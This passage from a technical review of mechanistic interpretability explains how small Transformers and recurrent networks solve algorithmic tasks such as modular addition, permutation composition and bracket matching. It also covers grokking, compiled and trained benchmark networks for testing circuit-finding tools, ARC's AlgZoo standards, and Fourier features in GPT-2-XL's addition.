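sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

For 7 + 6, the first identity gives (−0.31)(−0.81) − (−0.95)(−0.59) = −0.31, which is the cosine of 108°. To score each possible answer c, the network subtracts the angle of c from the angle of the sum and takes the cosine of the difference, cos(2π(13 − c)/10). This is largest at c = 3, where the difference is a full turn. By the first identity, the score is a weighted sum of the two values already computed, with weights that depend only on c, so the final matrix can calculate it.

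| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(2π(13 − c)/10) | −0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1.00 | −0.81 |
| Same, with all angles tripled | 0.81 | −0.81 | −0.31 | 1.00 | −0.31 | −0.81 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −1.00 | 0.31 |
| Sum of both rows | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −2.00 | −0.50 |

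The first row peaks at the right answer, 3, but the neighbouring answers 2 and 4 score almost as high, at 0.81. Tripling every angle makes the digits go round the circle three times as fast. The second row still peaks at 3, but its other high scores fall on different answers, so adding the two rows puts 3 ahead by 1.5.

With 113 possible answers, a single frequency separates them even less clearly. At frequency 14, where the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle 14 times, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.990. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed in most detail uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

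The steps match the parts of a Transformer fairly well. The embedding table holds the cosines and sines. The identities require multiplying a quantity from one number by a quantity from the other, and attention is a natural place for this because it multiplies attention weights by value vectors. Two of the four heads seem to do part of this multiplication, while the other two seem to amplify the waves. The feedforward layer finishes the sums, and the output matrix scores the possible answers.

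It is an open question whether a ListOps network would compute SM this way. There are only 100 pairs of digits, so a lookup table can be small, and Ito and colleagues' network uses one. A list of five digits would need several rounds of multiplication, or a layer that combines more than two numbers at a time. MAX and MIN lack the circular structure of SM.

### The evidence for the rotation account

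Nanda and colleagues first used a Fourier transform to split the embedding table's patterns across the 113 numbers into waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were significantly present, and later parts of the network made substantial use of five.

They then examined the matrix that converts the feedforward neurons' activity into scores. It consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies, and the remainder is less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. Along these directions, the neurons' activity followed the cosines and sines of the *sum* of the two inputs, as the identities predict. A single wave of this form explained 93 to 98% of the variation in each direction.

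Researchers also looked at neurons one at a time. For 433 of the 512, a formula that multiplies waves of a single frequency explains more than 85% of the neuron's activity. The other 79 fit less well, so even this explanation of a one-layer network has some gaps.

The ablations are the strongest evidence, because an explanation that had missed something important should make the network worse when it replaces the real activations. These are the losses (lower is better) after different changes:

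| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activity | 0.00000012 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the final scores | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten directions, keep everything else | 5.27 |

Without the ten directions, the network does worse than a uniform guess, which would produce a loss of about 4.73. Keeping only what the account describes lowers the loss, which suggests that the discarded activity was mostly noise. The improvement is tiny in absolute terms, though, because the network already almost always gave the right answer a probability close to 1.

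Retraining the network takes little compute, so researchers could also check whether the solution depended on the starting weights. In four more runs from different starting weights, the networks all used the rotation method, but each used only three or four frequencies, which differed from run to run. Removing those frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing everything else lowered it. Someone who had studied only the first network could have wasted a lot of time looking for a reason it used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

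### Explaining the delayed jump

Researchers reverse-engineered this network because of a puzzle about training. In 2022 Power and colleagues reported that small Transformers trained on algorithmic tasks often fit their training examples early, do badly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly improve, a pattern they called grokking. The modular addition network also soon answers all its training pairs correctly, but its test accuracy approaches 100% only after around 10,000 passes through the data. The accuracy curves don't show why test accuracy improves so late.

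Knowing the finished mechanism allowed Nanda and colleagues to look for it in saved copies of the network from earlier in training. They measured two quantities:

- Restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies in the scores, so it measures how good the rotation mechanism would be by itself.
- Excluded loss removes the five frequencies and tests on the *training* pairs, so it measures how well the network can answer them without rotation, from memory.

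Until about pass 1,400, the network memorises its training pairs. Its training loss and excluded loss both fall, so it does not need the five frequencies yet. From there to about pass 9,400, the training and test losses hardly move, but the excluded loss rises and the restricted loss starts to fall. The network still gets its training pairs right, but relies less on memory. The rotation mechanism forms during this plateau. From then until about pass 14,000, the memorised answers disappear and stop interfering with the mechanism, so test loss suddenly drops.

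The proposed cause is weight decay, a training setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Rotation does the task with smaller weights than memorisation, so once both exist, weight decay pushes the network towards rotation. The total size of the weights fell smoothly while the mechanism formed and sharply during the clean-up. The jump came much later with less weight decay, and never came without weight decay or some other regularisation. There was no delay when the networks had enough training data.

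The researchers could compute the restricted and excluded losses only after training, because both use the five frequencies found in the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes this as typical of such measures, and considers grokking the setting in which researchers have demonstrated them most completely. Nanda and colleagues mention a version that tries all 56 frequencies and takes the largest excluded loss, which would not require knowing the frequencies beforehand. But this version still assumes that the network will learn a method based on waves, and they say they could not have predicted when the jump would happen.

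Later work tested the explanation better by using it to make new predictions. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts, Varma and colleagues described grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit, which differ in how efficiently they use their weights. They predicted two behaviours from this and then found both. In ungrokking, a network that had learned to generalise starts failing on new examples again. In semi-grokking, the late improvement stops at partial accuracy. Liu and colleagues showed that researchers can produce or prevent grokking by changing the size of the starting weights, and that it occurs outside algorithmic tasks.

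### Nanda's method and his reservation

Nanda has drawn a general method from this work. A researcher who is confused by some behaviour of neural networks should:

1. simplify to the smallest setting that still shows the behaviour and is still interesting
2. reverse-engineer the resulting network in as much detail as possible
3. extrapolate, by asking which of the findings should hold more widely
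4. verify those on other examples, such as larger networks, different tasks, other random seeds or earlier points in training.

To study grokking, Nanda and colleagues simplified Power and colleagues' setup from two-layer networks and several tasks to one layer and one task. From this simpler case, they extrapolated that the generalising mechanism grows gradually while memorisation hides it. They checked this claim with other seeds, network sizes, prime numbers and a few more algorithmic tasks.

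The third step is the easiest to get wrong. Nanda guessed that some of the broader insights would carry over to other problems but the Fourier part would not, though researchers have since found Fourier features in language models too. He also warns that it is hard to build a small model of a confusing behaviour, because it has to keep whatever causes the behaviour, and nobody knows yet what that is.

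He has described algorithmic tasks as interpretability on easy mode, good for beginners and for testing techniques, and said that they excited him less in general than some of the field's other open problems. He makes an exception for small tasks built to explain a particular puzzle. By that standard, explaining how one more network sorts a list is worth much less than the grokking result, even if the explanation is equally complete.

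### Programs compiled into weights

Researchers can check an explanation of a trained network only by using another method, such as ablation, which may have its own flaws. To find out whether these methods work, they need networks whose mechanism they already know.

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a Transformer. The programs are in RASP, a small language whose operations resemble the parts of a Transformer. The compiler turns operations that work on each position separately into feedforward blocks, and operations that select some positions and average their values into attention heads. It then arranges these in layers and gives every variable its own space in the residual stream.

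One program that Lindner and colleagues compiled into a Transformer computes, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input x a c x, the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled network has two attention blocks and two feedforward blocks. The first feedforward block marks each "x" with a 1, the second attention block averages these marks, and the other two blocks do nothing. Researchers can check any interpretability tool against this known solution, and a method that assigns an important role to the first attention block is wrong. Lindner and colleagues also compiled programs for sorting and for checking whether brackets balance.

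A weakness of testing on compiled networks is that they differ from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are exactly zero, and each variable has its own space, whereas trained networks often store many quantities in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. A tool could do well on compiled networks by exploiting these differences, then fail on a trained one. Lindner and colleagues accept this, and recommend treating tests on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation of a technique".

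The researchers also tried to make the networks more realistic by using gradient training to learn how to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The counting network went from 14 dimensions to 6 with no loss of performance. A compressed sorting network sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 would mean that they point in the same direction. The original has a separate slot for each position a number could move to, while the compressed network seems to store the position as a single quantity on a scale.

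This happened even though the training penalised any difference from the original layers and could change only one matrix. After even this limited training, the original program no longer described the network exactly and was no longer a reliable marking key. Making a network more realistic may therefore mean that researchers no longer know its mechanism.

### Training a network to follow a given program

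In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this trade-off by training ordinary-looking networks to follow a known program at every step. They assign each step of the program to a particular head or feedforward block, then use activation patching as a training signal. They take two inputs and replace one step's value on the first input with its value on the second, in both the program and the network. The network is penalised if its output then differs from the program's.

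Earlier researchers had developed that method, but parts of the network with no assigned step can still affect the answer. For instance, a network meant to compute 3x + 2 in one component can pass every swap test while other components also contribute to the result. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swap the activations of the unassigned parts and penalise any change in the answer. They trained each network until it passed both kinds of test on all its validation examples. The collection has 86 networks, 85 of them based on compiled programs.

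Researchers compared networks trained to follow a known solution with networks trained normally on the same tasks, to check whether the first kind was more realistic than compiled networks. In the example they show, both trained networks have similar weight distributions, while the compiled network's weights are mostly zero. A circuit-finding tool also behaved more similarly on the two kinds of trained network than on compiled and normally trained ones.

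They then ran five circuit-finding tools on 16 of the networks and scored how well each tool ranked the true connections above the false ones. The score they used, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen true connection ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The results were:

- ACDC, which patches connections and discards those that make little difference, was clearly better than subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network's components. In a random pairing of their scores, ACDC would win about 74% of the time, with a p-value of about 0.0004. An earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, could not separate the two.
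- Edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of every patch at once from the network's gradients, did poorly.
- EAP with integrated gradients, which averages the gradients over several points between the two inputs, was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

This result is useful because researchers had been choosing among these tools without knowing which ones found true circuits. Plain EAP's poor result may be partly an artefact, though. Gupta and colleagues noticed that their networks have very small gradients, possibly because they trained them to perfection, and EAP would do worse on such networks because it relies on gradients.

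This also weakens an argument by Gupta and colleagues. They acknowledge that their networks are small and perform only one task each, but say that a tool which cannot find the circuit in them will not be faithful on large models either. This holds if the small networks are easier to analyze in every respect, but Lindner and colleagues had already pointed out that some methods might rely on properties that real models have and artificial ones lack. So a failure on one of these networks is a warning about the tool, but it could also result from how the network was made. Under zero ablation, some parts with no assigned role also affect the answer. Gupta and colleagues accept that their circuits may therefore not be entirely true, though they note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

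A network whose weights resemble a normal network's may still be organised differently. The researchers chose where every step happens and made everything else irrelevant, whereas a network that learns freely can spread one step over several heads or perform it twice. Naturally trained networks that people have already reverse-engineered would be more realistic test cases, but they take a lot of work to analyse, and Lindner and colleagues note that even careful analyses can be incomplete or wrong.

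### Scoring the same tools with and without a marking key

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes one network with a known circuit and several pretrained language models, so researchers can compare the two kinds of test. The known circuit performs indirect object identification. Given "After Ana and Tom had lunch, Tom passed the bill to", the model should answer "Ana".

For a pretrained model there is no list of true connections, so the benchmark measures whether a proposed circuit can do the work of the whole model. If m is the gap in score between the right and the wrong answer, then

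faithfulness = (m of the circuit − m of the empty circuit) / (m of the full model − m of the empty circuit)

The empty circuit is the model with every component ablated. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full model's gap. The benchmark calculates faithfulness for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and reports the average distance from 1, so 0 is the best possible score.

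| Method | Known circuit (1 is perfect) | GPT-2, same task (0 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP, activations from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP with integrated gradients, best version for the known circuit | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes (no patching) | 0.71 | 0.42 |

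Faster methods try to approximate exact patching, which scores best on GPT-2 but does worse than a random ranking on the known circuit. *MIB* offers two possible reasons. Exact patching is so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples, and it measures each connection separately, which can mislead when several connections matter together. ACDC also patches connections, but it leaves each discarded connection out while it tests the next one, which may partly explain why it did so well on Gupta and colleagues' networks.

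The two columns also differ on EAP with average activations, which is second best on the known circuit but about ten times further from perfect than the other version on GPT-2. The GPT-2 test ablates the rest of the model with activations from another input, so it favours methods that also use activations from another input. A good GPT-2 score shows that a circuit preserves the behaviour under this kind of ablation, while comparison with the known circuit shows whether the method found the right connections. But the known-circuit column comes from a single small network, and the random ranking averaged 0.44 over three tries instead of the expected 0.5, so small differences in this column mean little.

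The benchmark's other half uses a known solution in a way that also works on large pretrained models. The researchers write down a procedure for the *task* and test whether the model has a matching internal variable. For two-digit addition, one such variable is the carry. In 17 + 25, the units add up to 12 and carry a 1, while in 30 + 47 nothing carries. If the written procedure uses the carry from 30 + 47 when adding 17 + 25, its answer changes from 42 to 32. To test a claim that certain activations in a language model hold the carry, researchers copy those activations from the second problem into the first. If the claim is right, the model should also answer 32. The score is the proportion of such swaps for which the model and the procedure give the same answer.

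This is the patching experiment described earlier for MAX's result. It needs only the intermediate values, which any algorithmic task provides. A low score does not prove that the model lacks a carry, because the researchers may have looked in the wrong place or written down a procedure that the model does not use.

The benchmark has a public leaderboard, and a 2025 competition used it to compare new methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that the best ways to improve circuit finding were to combine several methods and to filter out components whose measured importance was unstable. Methods that used non-linear functions, instead of looking for straight directions in the activations, gave the biggest gains in locating variables such as the carry. That improvement is harder to interpret because a flexible function, like a flexible probe, may compute the variable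 itself instead of finding it in the model.

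## Does knowing the task's solution mean understanding the model?

A researcher who knows how to solve a task may still not know how a particular network solves it. In ListOps, the definition of SM (sum modulo 10) fixes only the answer. Ordinary addition, table lookup and rotation all produce that answer, and a trained network might use any of these, combine several, or take a shortcut. A model can therefore fail a test for carrying simply because it adds by a method that has no carry. Researchers get the definition from the task's generator and usually know at least one algorithm, but they have to examine the network to find the one it uses.

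### Two ways to add on a circle

The rotation method for modular addition is also called the Clock because it adds angles the way a clock hand does. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two one-layer Transformers to add numbers modulo 59. Model B had ordinary learned attention, while Model A had constant attention weights, so Model A could only add the two numbers' vectors before the feedforward part. Both networks placed the numbers around circles, but Model A did not seem to add the angles.

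Zhong and colleagues proposed that Model A uses the midpoint between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle, and called this method the Pizza. On the earlier circle of ten digits, these five pairs all sum to 3 modulo 10:

| Pair | Angles | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 | 252° and 216° | 234° | 0.95 |
| 8 + 5 | 288° and 180° | 234° | 0.59 |
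| 1 + 2 | 36° and 72° | 54° | 0.95 |
| 0 + 3 | 0° and 108° | 54° | 0.59 |
| 9 + 4 | 324° and 144° | none | 0 |

The directions 54° and 234° are opposite ends of one line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. The method breaks down for the last pair, 9 and 4, because they are directly opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 8 and 3 is also the centre, but their sum is 1, so the network cannot distinguish the two pairs from this circle alone.

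For a circle of frequency k, the two methods give these scores to a candidate answer c:

Clock: cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

Pizza: |cos(πk(a − b)/59)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. The Clock relies on attention to multiply, whereas the Pizza needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from the ReLU function in the feedforward part. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0.

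To tell the Clock and Pizza algorithms apart, the researchers cut each network's embeddings down to a single circle. Model A's accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero at particular differences between the two inputs, as the extra factor in the Pizza formula predicts. Model B's accuracy did not depend on the difference. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in Model A's scores on each circle, while the Clock formula explained about 75%. The full Model A is still accurate because it combines several circles, and numbers opposite each other on one circle are not opposite on another.

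Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention partway between constant and learned. As the learned share rose, the networks switched sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at a higher share. Only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers did. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work to analyze in detail.

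Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute the distinction in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded two of Zhong and colleagues' networks, one of each type, and grouped the neurons by frequency. If attention had already added the angles in the Clock network, pairs with the same sum would land on the same point, and all the pairs together would form a ring. Instead, the inputs to the neurons formed a filled disc in both networks, the pattern that adding two vectors produces. The neurons in both also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together. They concluded that both networks use the same algorithm and that the Clock does not arise in practice.

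*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a similarity at a coarser level. In both types of network, each group of neurons narrows the answer to numbers at roughly regular intervals, about every fourth number for frequency 15. Together, the groups identify one answer, much as the Chinese Remainder Theorem lets us recover a number from its remainders.

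This does not fully settle the matter, because the two teams measured different things. The disc is good evidence that attention does not finish adding the angles in Model B, but it does not by itself explain why Model B's accuracy on a single circle does not depend on the difference between the inputs, while Model A's does. Whether the networks share an algorithm depends partly on whether this difference between the models counts. The question remains partly open even though the task has only 3,481 input pairs, all with known answers.

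### Three explanations of networks that combine permutations

A second dispute concerns the task of combining two rearrangements of five objects into the single rearrangement that results from doing both. Mathematicians call the set of all 120 rearrangements S5. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer on this task and concluded that the networks multiply matrices.

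Their explanation uses a representation, which assigns a matrix to each rearrangement so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. The network supposedly looks up the matrices for the inputs a and b and multiplies them. It then scores each candidate c by multiplying this product by the matrix that undoes c and adding up the diagonal entries of the resulting matrix. This sum is largest when c is the right answer. The rotation method is a special case in which the matrices rotate a plane.

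The evidence looked strong because two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores, and discarding everything else lowered the loss by 70%. The embeddings also consisted almost entirely of these two representations.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found a different mechanism. Suppose the question is whether the two rearrangements together move object 1 to place 5. If the first one moves it to place 3, the second one must move whatever is in place 3 to place 5. A neuron can check this by adding one number from each input. The first input's number is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on which of the five places object 1 moves to. The second input's number depends on which place's object it moves to place 5, and uses the same five values with opposite signs. The sum is zero exactly when object 1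 ends up in place 5.

An active neuron is therefore evidence that the object is *not* in that place, and checking all 25 combinations of object and place identifies the rearrangement. The rearrangements that put a given object in a given place form a set called a coset. The neurons also use other kinds of cosets.

Stander and colleagues changed their networks to test this account:

| Change to the network | Accuracy over 128 runs |
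|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's numbers | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both inputs' numbers | 100% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% |

The last change also lowered the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The coset account predicts this improvement, because ReLU discards negative sums that are as informative as positive ones, but the matrix account does not. Stander and colleagues also proved that counting shared cosets would produce scores that correlate with Chughtai and colleagues' matrix scores, so that correlation does not favor either explanation. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication except in the sign representation, which assigns each rearrangement a single number, 1 or −1.

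Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then found that both groups had described real properties of the neurons but missed how they fit together. In the main S5 example, each matrix rearranges the same five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of points, so a complete set needs 25 neurons. This also explains why Chughtai and colleagues saw networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another. The rarer one needs at least ten points, and therefore at least 100 neurons.

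One test uses an explanation of how a network works to guarantee a minimum accuracy. A program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates the gap between the correct answer's score and the next highest score. It then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the gap is larger than this bound, the real network must be right. A useful explanation should make this faster than running the network on all 14,400 input pairs.

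The program took 0.75 seconds on average across 100 trained networks, while trying every pair took 2.20 seconds. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks but gave no guarantee for about half. Many of those did not fit the explanation, for instance because some pairs of points were missing. The program based on cosets alone could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any network.

Wu and colleagues also ran Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not work the way the coset account describes, and the results went in the same direction. Passing those tests is therefore only weak evidence for the account. The 0% guarantee is not strong evidence against it either, since Wu and colleagues may have been too pessimistic about the parts the account does not specify.

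### Accurate bracket matching with unreadable attention

The usual way to match brackets is to keep a stack of open ones, as the left-to-right reader of ListOps does. Researchers had reported attention heads that looked like a stack, with each position attending to the last unmatched opening bracket. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* whether a network needs this pattern to be accurate.

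Wen and colleagues started from the fact that a matched pair of brackets has no effect on which closing bracket is valid later. In a two-layer Transformer whose first layer records each bracket's type and depth, the second layer can therefore let the contributions of the two brackets in every matched pair cancel each other. This leaves only the contributions of the unmatched opening brackets, and the feedforward part can pick out the deepest one. Under some technical conditions, they proved that this cancellation is both necessary and sufficient for perfect prediction at every length.

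Many attention patterns satisfy the condition, including one that gives equal weight to every earlier token. The researchers trained networks with attention fixed to this uniform pattern and got accuracy above 99%, even though a plot of the attention weights would show nothing about brackets.

They then used ordinary training on two-layer networks with one head per layer, using sequences of fewer than 28 tokens with two bracket types and at most four levels of nesting. All of the networks predicted the closing bracket with at least 97% accuracy, but their attention was usually not stack-like. Across 40 random starting weights, the average squared difference between two networks' attention maps on the same input was 2.20, or 2.27 without position encoding, compared with 2.85 for completely random maps.

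Wen and colleagues also proved that two networks that compute different functions can contain an identical weight matrix. They say their criticism applies to methods that examine one component at a time and does not contradict work that reconstructs whole circuits. It is, however, a reason not to rely on attention maps alone, as in the published ListOps trace. Csordás and colleagues had found readable, tree-like attention in a network that generalised badly, while Wen and colleagues found unreadable attention in accurate networks.

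### AlgZoo's two standards for an explanation

If two explanations both fit most of the evidence, researchers need to measure how much each one explains. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, proposes two such measures. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of recurrent networks and Transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple algorithmic task. ARC released the collection during a debate about whether full explanations are a sensible goal.

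ARC treats an explanation of a trained network as a way to estimate its performance from its weights by reasoning about the structure instead of running examples. For a network that chooses between ten answers, "10% accuracy" is a crude estimate of this kind.

The practical standard compares the estimate with random sampling, which runs the network on random inputs and counts correct answers. For the same amount of computation, the estimate's average squared error should be no higher than sampling's. Sampling is hard to beat. On a network with 95.3% accuracy, 10,000 random inputs give a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points. For the 432-parameter network described below, that takes roughly 29 million multiplications, which is very little work for a modern computer.

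Sampling works poorly when failures are rare, because a network that fails on one in a billion inputs will almost certainly show no failures in the sample. ARC is especially interested in estimating such low probabilities.

Surprise accounting is the stricter standard. It adds up, in bits, how surprising the explanation itself is and how surprising the network's accuracy remains given that explanation. For example, if the explanation depends on a weight being positive when it could equally have been negative, that adds one bit to the total.

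ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is as small as the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. For example, picking the best of a thousand random networks uses about 10 bits. A list of every input and its output would account for the accuracy perfectly but take far too many bits.

ARC's standards have the same purpose as Wu and colleagues' guarantees, but Wu and colleagues compare their program with trying every input. Sampling a tenth of the 14,400 input pairs would be faster than that program and would give a good estimate, though no guarantee. AlgZoo's second-largest-number networks can't be tested on every input because they take arbitrary real numbers.

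### The second-largest-number networks

ARC spent the longest on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Each one reads the numbers in order and updates a list of hidden values, h:

new h = ReLU(W · h + v · x)

Here x is the latest number, and W and v are learned weights. After the last number, another matrix turns h into a score for each position.

The smallest network has 10 parameters and two hidden values. It reads two numbers and has to find the smaller one. ARC built a perfect version by hand. For the inputs 3 and 5, its hidden values are (3, 0) after the first number and (2, 0) after the second. The 2 is the amount by which the second number exceeds the first. The scores are 2 and −2, so the network chooses the first position, which holds the 3. With the inputs reversed, the final values are (0, 2) and the network chooses the second position.

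The trained network is slightly different, with an error rate of about 1 in 13,000. The difference between its two scores is a linear function of the inputs within each of six regions. In four regions, the network always gives the right answer. In the other two, the answer is right only if two coefficients are almost equal, and they agree to within about 1 part in 2,048. The network therefore fails only in a thin wedge of inputs where the two input numbers are nearly equal. The error rate calculated from the size of this wedge is very close to the measured one.

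Sampling would need tens of thousands of inputs to get this precision, while ARC's estimate takes a handful of operations. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights takes 14 bits, the four easy regions take 4, and the two near-equalities take 11 each, for a total of 40 bits. ARC considers this a full explanation because training plausibly needed about that much optimisation. ARC did not measure the optimisation, so the stricter standard partly depends on judgement.

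The 32-parameter network has four hidden values, reads three numbers and has an accuracy of 98.5%. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, so ARC no longer wanted to check them one by one. Instead, it used approximate symmetries in the weights to handle similar regions together. The resulting estimate roughly matches the result from sampling, and ARC thinks it more or less understands the network, though it is less sure about this.

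**432 parameters.** With 16 hidden values and ten numbers to read, this network gets 95.3% of its inputs right. Checking regions is hopeless here, so ARC looked for hidden values with a recognisable meaning, and found five that depend almost entirely on one another. The table gives what they would hold after the numbers 0.3, 1.9, 0.8 and 1.2:

| Hidden value | What it approximately computes | Example |
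|---|---|---|
| 2 | largest number before the latest one (or 0) | 1.9 |
| 4 | how much the latest number raises the maximum | 0 |
| 7 | the maximum minus the latest number | 0.7 |
| 6 | the same, leaving the second-latest number out of the maximum | 0.7 |
| 1 | the same, leaving the third-latest number out of the maximum | 0 |

At each step, value 2 increases by value 4, which updates its maximum. Value 4 then becomes the new number minus the old maximum, or 0 if that is negative. The other three values build on these two.

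Leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest. In the example, leaving out 0.8 doesn't change the maximum, so value 6 equals value 7. Leaving out 1.9 lowers the maximum to 1.2, the latest number, so value 1 is 0. The network therefore has enough information to tell that 1.9 is the largest of the four numbers and 1.2 is the second largest.

ARC used this idea to build a network by hand with 22 hidden values. It computes the maximum with each of the ten numbers left out in turn and reaches 99% accuracy. But the handmade network explains little about the trained one, which has only 16 hidden values and makes more mistakes. Most of its other 11 values depend on many others at once, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's values to those in its own design.

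The descriptions of the five values are also approximate, and their errors matter more for the more complicated values. ARC did not track how these errors affect the answer, so the explanation gives no estimate of the network's accuracy that could compete with sampling. In particular, it does not account for the 4.7% of inputs on which the network fails.

ARC has made this network a public challenge. A winning method must estimate the network's accuracy as well as sampling does for the same amount of computation. Because a single estimate could be right by luck, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many altered copies. It would consider success on most of its larger networks a major breakthrough. ARC argues that large language models can easily do these tasks, so anyone who hopes to understand such models fully should first be able to explain these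 networks.

### Predicting failures from a partial explanation

An explanation can fall far short of ARC's standard and still be useful. The Pizza account describes a network's behaviour on one circle and correctly predicts which pairs of numbers the network will get wrong when the other circles are removed. Knowing how the weight-sparse network estimates depth was enough to predict that long lists would cause it to make errors.

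Wen and colleagues' cancellation condition goes further, because they used it to improve accuracy. They measured how badly each trained network violated the condition, then tested the networks on sequences of 400 to 500 tokens, about 16 times the training length. Networks with larger violations tended to be less accurate. Adding a training penalty for changing the prediction after an irrelevant matched pair reduced violations and raised accuracy on long sequences, and it did not require explaining what each attention weight was doing.

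ARC accepts that partial success could help in practice with estimating rare failures. A weaker standard would require an explanation to make a prediction about a stated class of inputs before the test, and competing explanations would have to disagree on that prediction. The explanation would not have to account for every neuron or for the overall accuracy. The absolute-value test on the permutation networks meets the last condition, because the matrix and coset explanations predict different results. However, Wu and colleagues' results show that the explanation the test supports can still be incomplete.

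Such a standard cannot show that a network has no other failures. In the 432-parameter network, the 11 hidden values without a clear explanation could cause errors on inputs nobody thought to test. Researchers need something closer to Wu and colleagues' guarantees to rule out failures, but they can find some failures with less.

For ListOps, researchers might explain only that a network evaluates four levels of nesting and ignores anything deeper. They could test this on pairs of expressions that differ only at the fifth level and have different correct answers. If the explanation is right, the network will give the same answer to both expressions in each pair. Researchers can make this prediction without knowing how the network computes a median.

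## Do findings from small models hold in large language models?

Some language models that add ordinary numbers place them on circles, as the modular addition network did, so addition is a good test of whether findings from a small model hold in a large one. The answer depends on what "hold" means:

- The large model may use the same mechanism. It carries out the same steps, so an explanation of the small network correctly predicts what happens when researchers intervene on the large one.
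- It may share only a motif. One recognisable part recurs, such as numbers on circles, inside a procedure that otherwise differs.
- Only the method of study may carry over. Researchers can use probes and activation patching on both models, but they find different things.

### Circles in ordinary addition

The modular addition network needed only the remainder of a sum, which it could represent as a point on a circle. Ordinary addition also needs the size of the sum, which a circle of ten digits can't represent because 8, 18 and 108 all fall on the same point.

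In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied how GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI language model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters, adds numbers. They trained it further on sums of two numbers up to 260, worded in five ways, such as "Put together 15 and 93. Answer:". It then got 99.74% of new sums right.

Each layer raises or lowers the scores of the possible answers, and a Fourier transform splits these changes into waves. Long waves raise the scores of all numbers of roughly the right size, while short waves, mainly with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, raise the scores of numbers with the right remainder. For 15 + 93, one feedforward block raises the scores of all even numbers. The sum of the five largest waves alone was enough to single out 108.

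To check that the model needs these waves, Zhou and colleagues removed them from the outputs of its attention layers, its feedforward blocks, or both. These are the accuracies:

| Waves removed | From attention | From feedforward blocks | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors also fit the explanation. Without long waves in the feedforward blocks, answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit. Without short waves in attention, they were off by less than 6. The attention layers and feedforward blocks also seem to compensate for each other on remainders, because removing the short waves from both lowers accuracy by about 73 points, while removing them from only one lowers it by 21 or 2.

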